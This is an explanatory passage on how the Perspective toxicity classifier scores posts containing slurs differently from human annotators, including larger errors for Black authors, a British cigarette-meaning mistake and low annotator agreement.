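For the N-word, the difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective gave every post containing the word at least 0.40, so its scores were much less accurate for posts by Black authors. For "bitch", the difference was small either way (0.18 and 0.22), perhaps because the word is now so common. For the anti-gay slur, it was about 0.3 in both cases. Some of that error arose because the short form of the slur also means a cigarette in Britain. Perspective scored a post about smoking 20 of them at once far higher than the annotators did.

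Researchers could fix the cigarette error by scoring British posts separately. Separate scores for each community of speakers might also help with the N-word, but websites often have no information about who wrote a post, and estimating the writer's identity brought no clear improvement in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*.

Knowing who wrote a post would not settle every case either. Even when *IYKYK*'s annotators assumed that the writer belonged to their own group, their agreement on whether to report a post was only 0.17 to 0.20 out of 1. These figures are rough because the study had only six to nine annotators per slur, recruited through AI research networks. In interviews, some annotators attributed their differing views to their upbringing and personal experience with the word.
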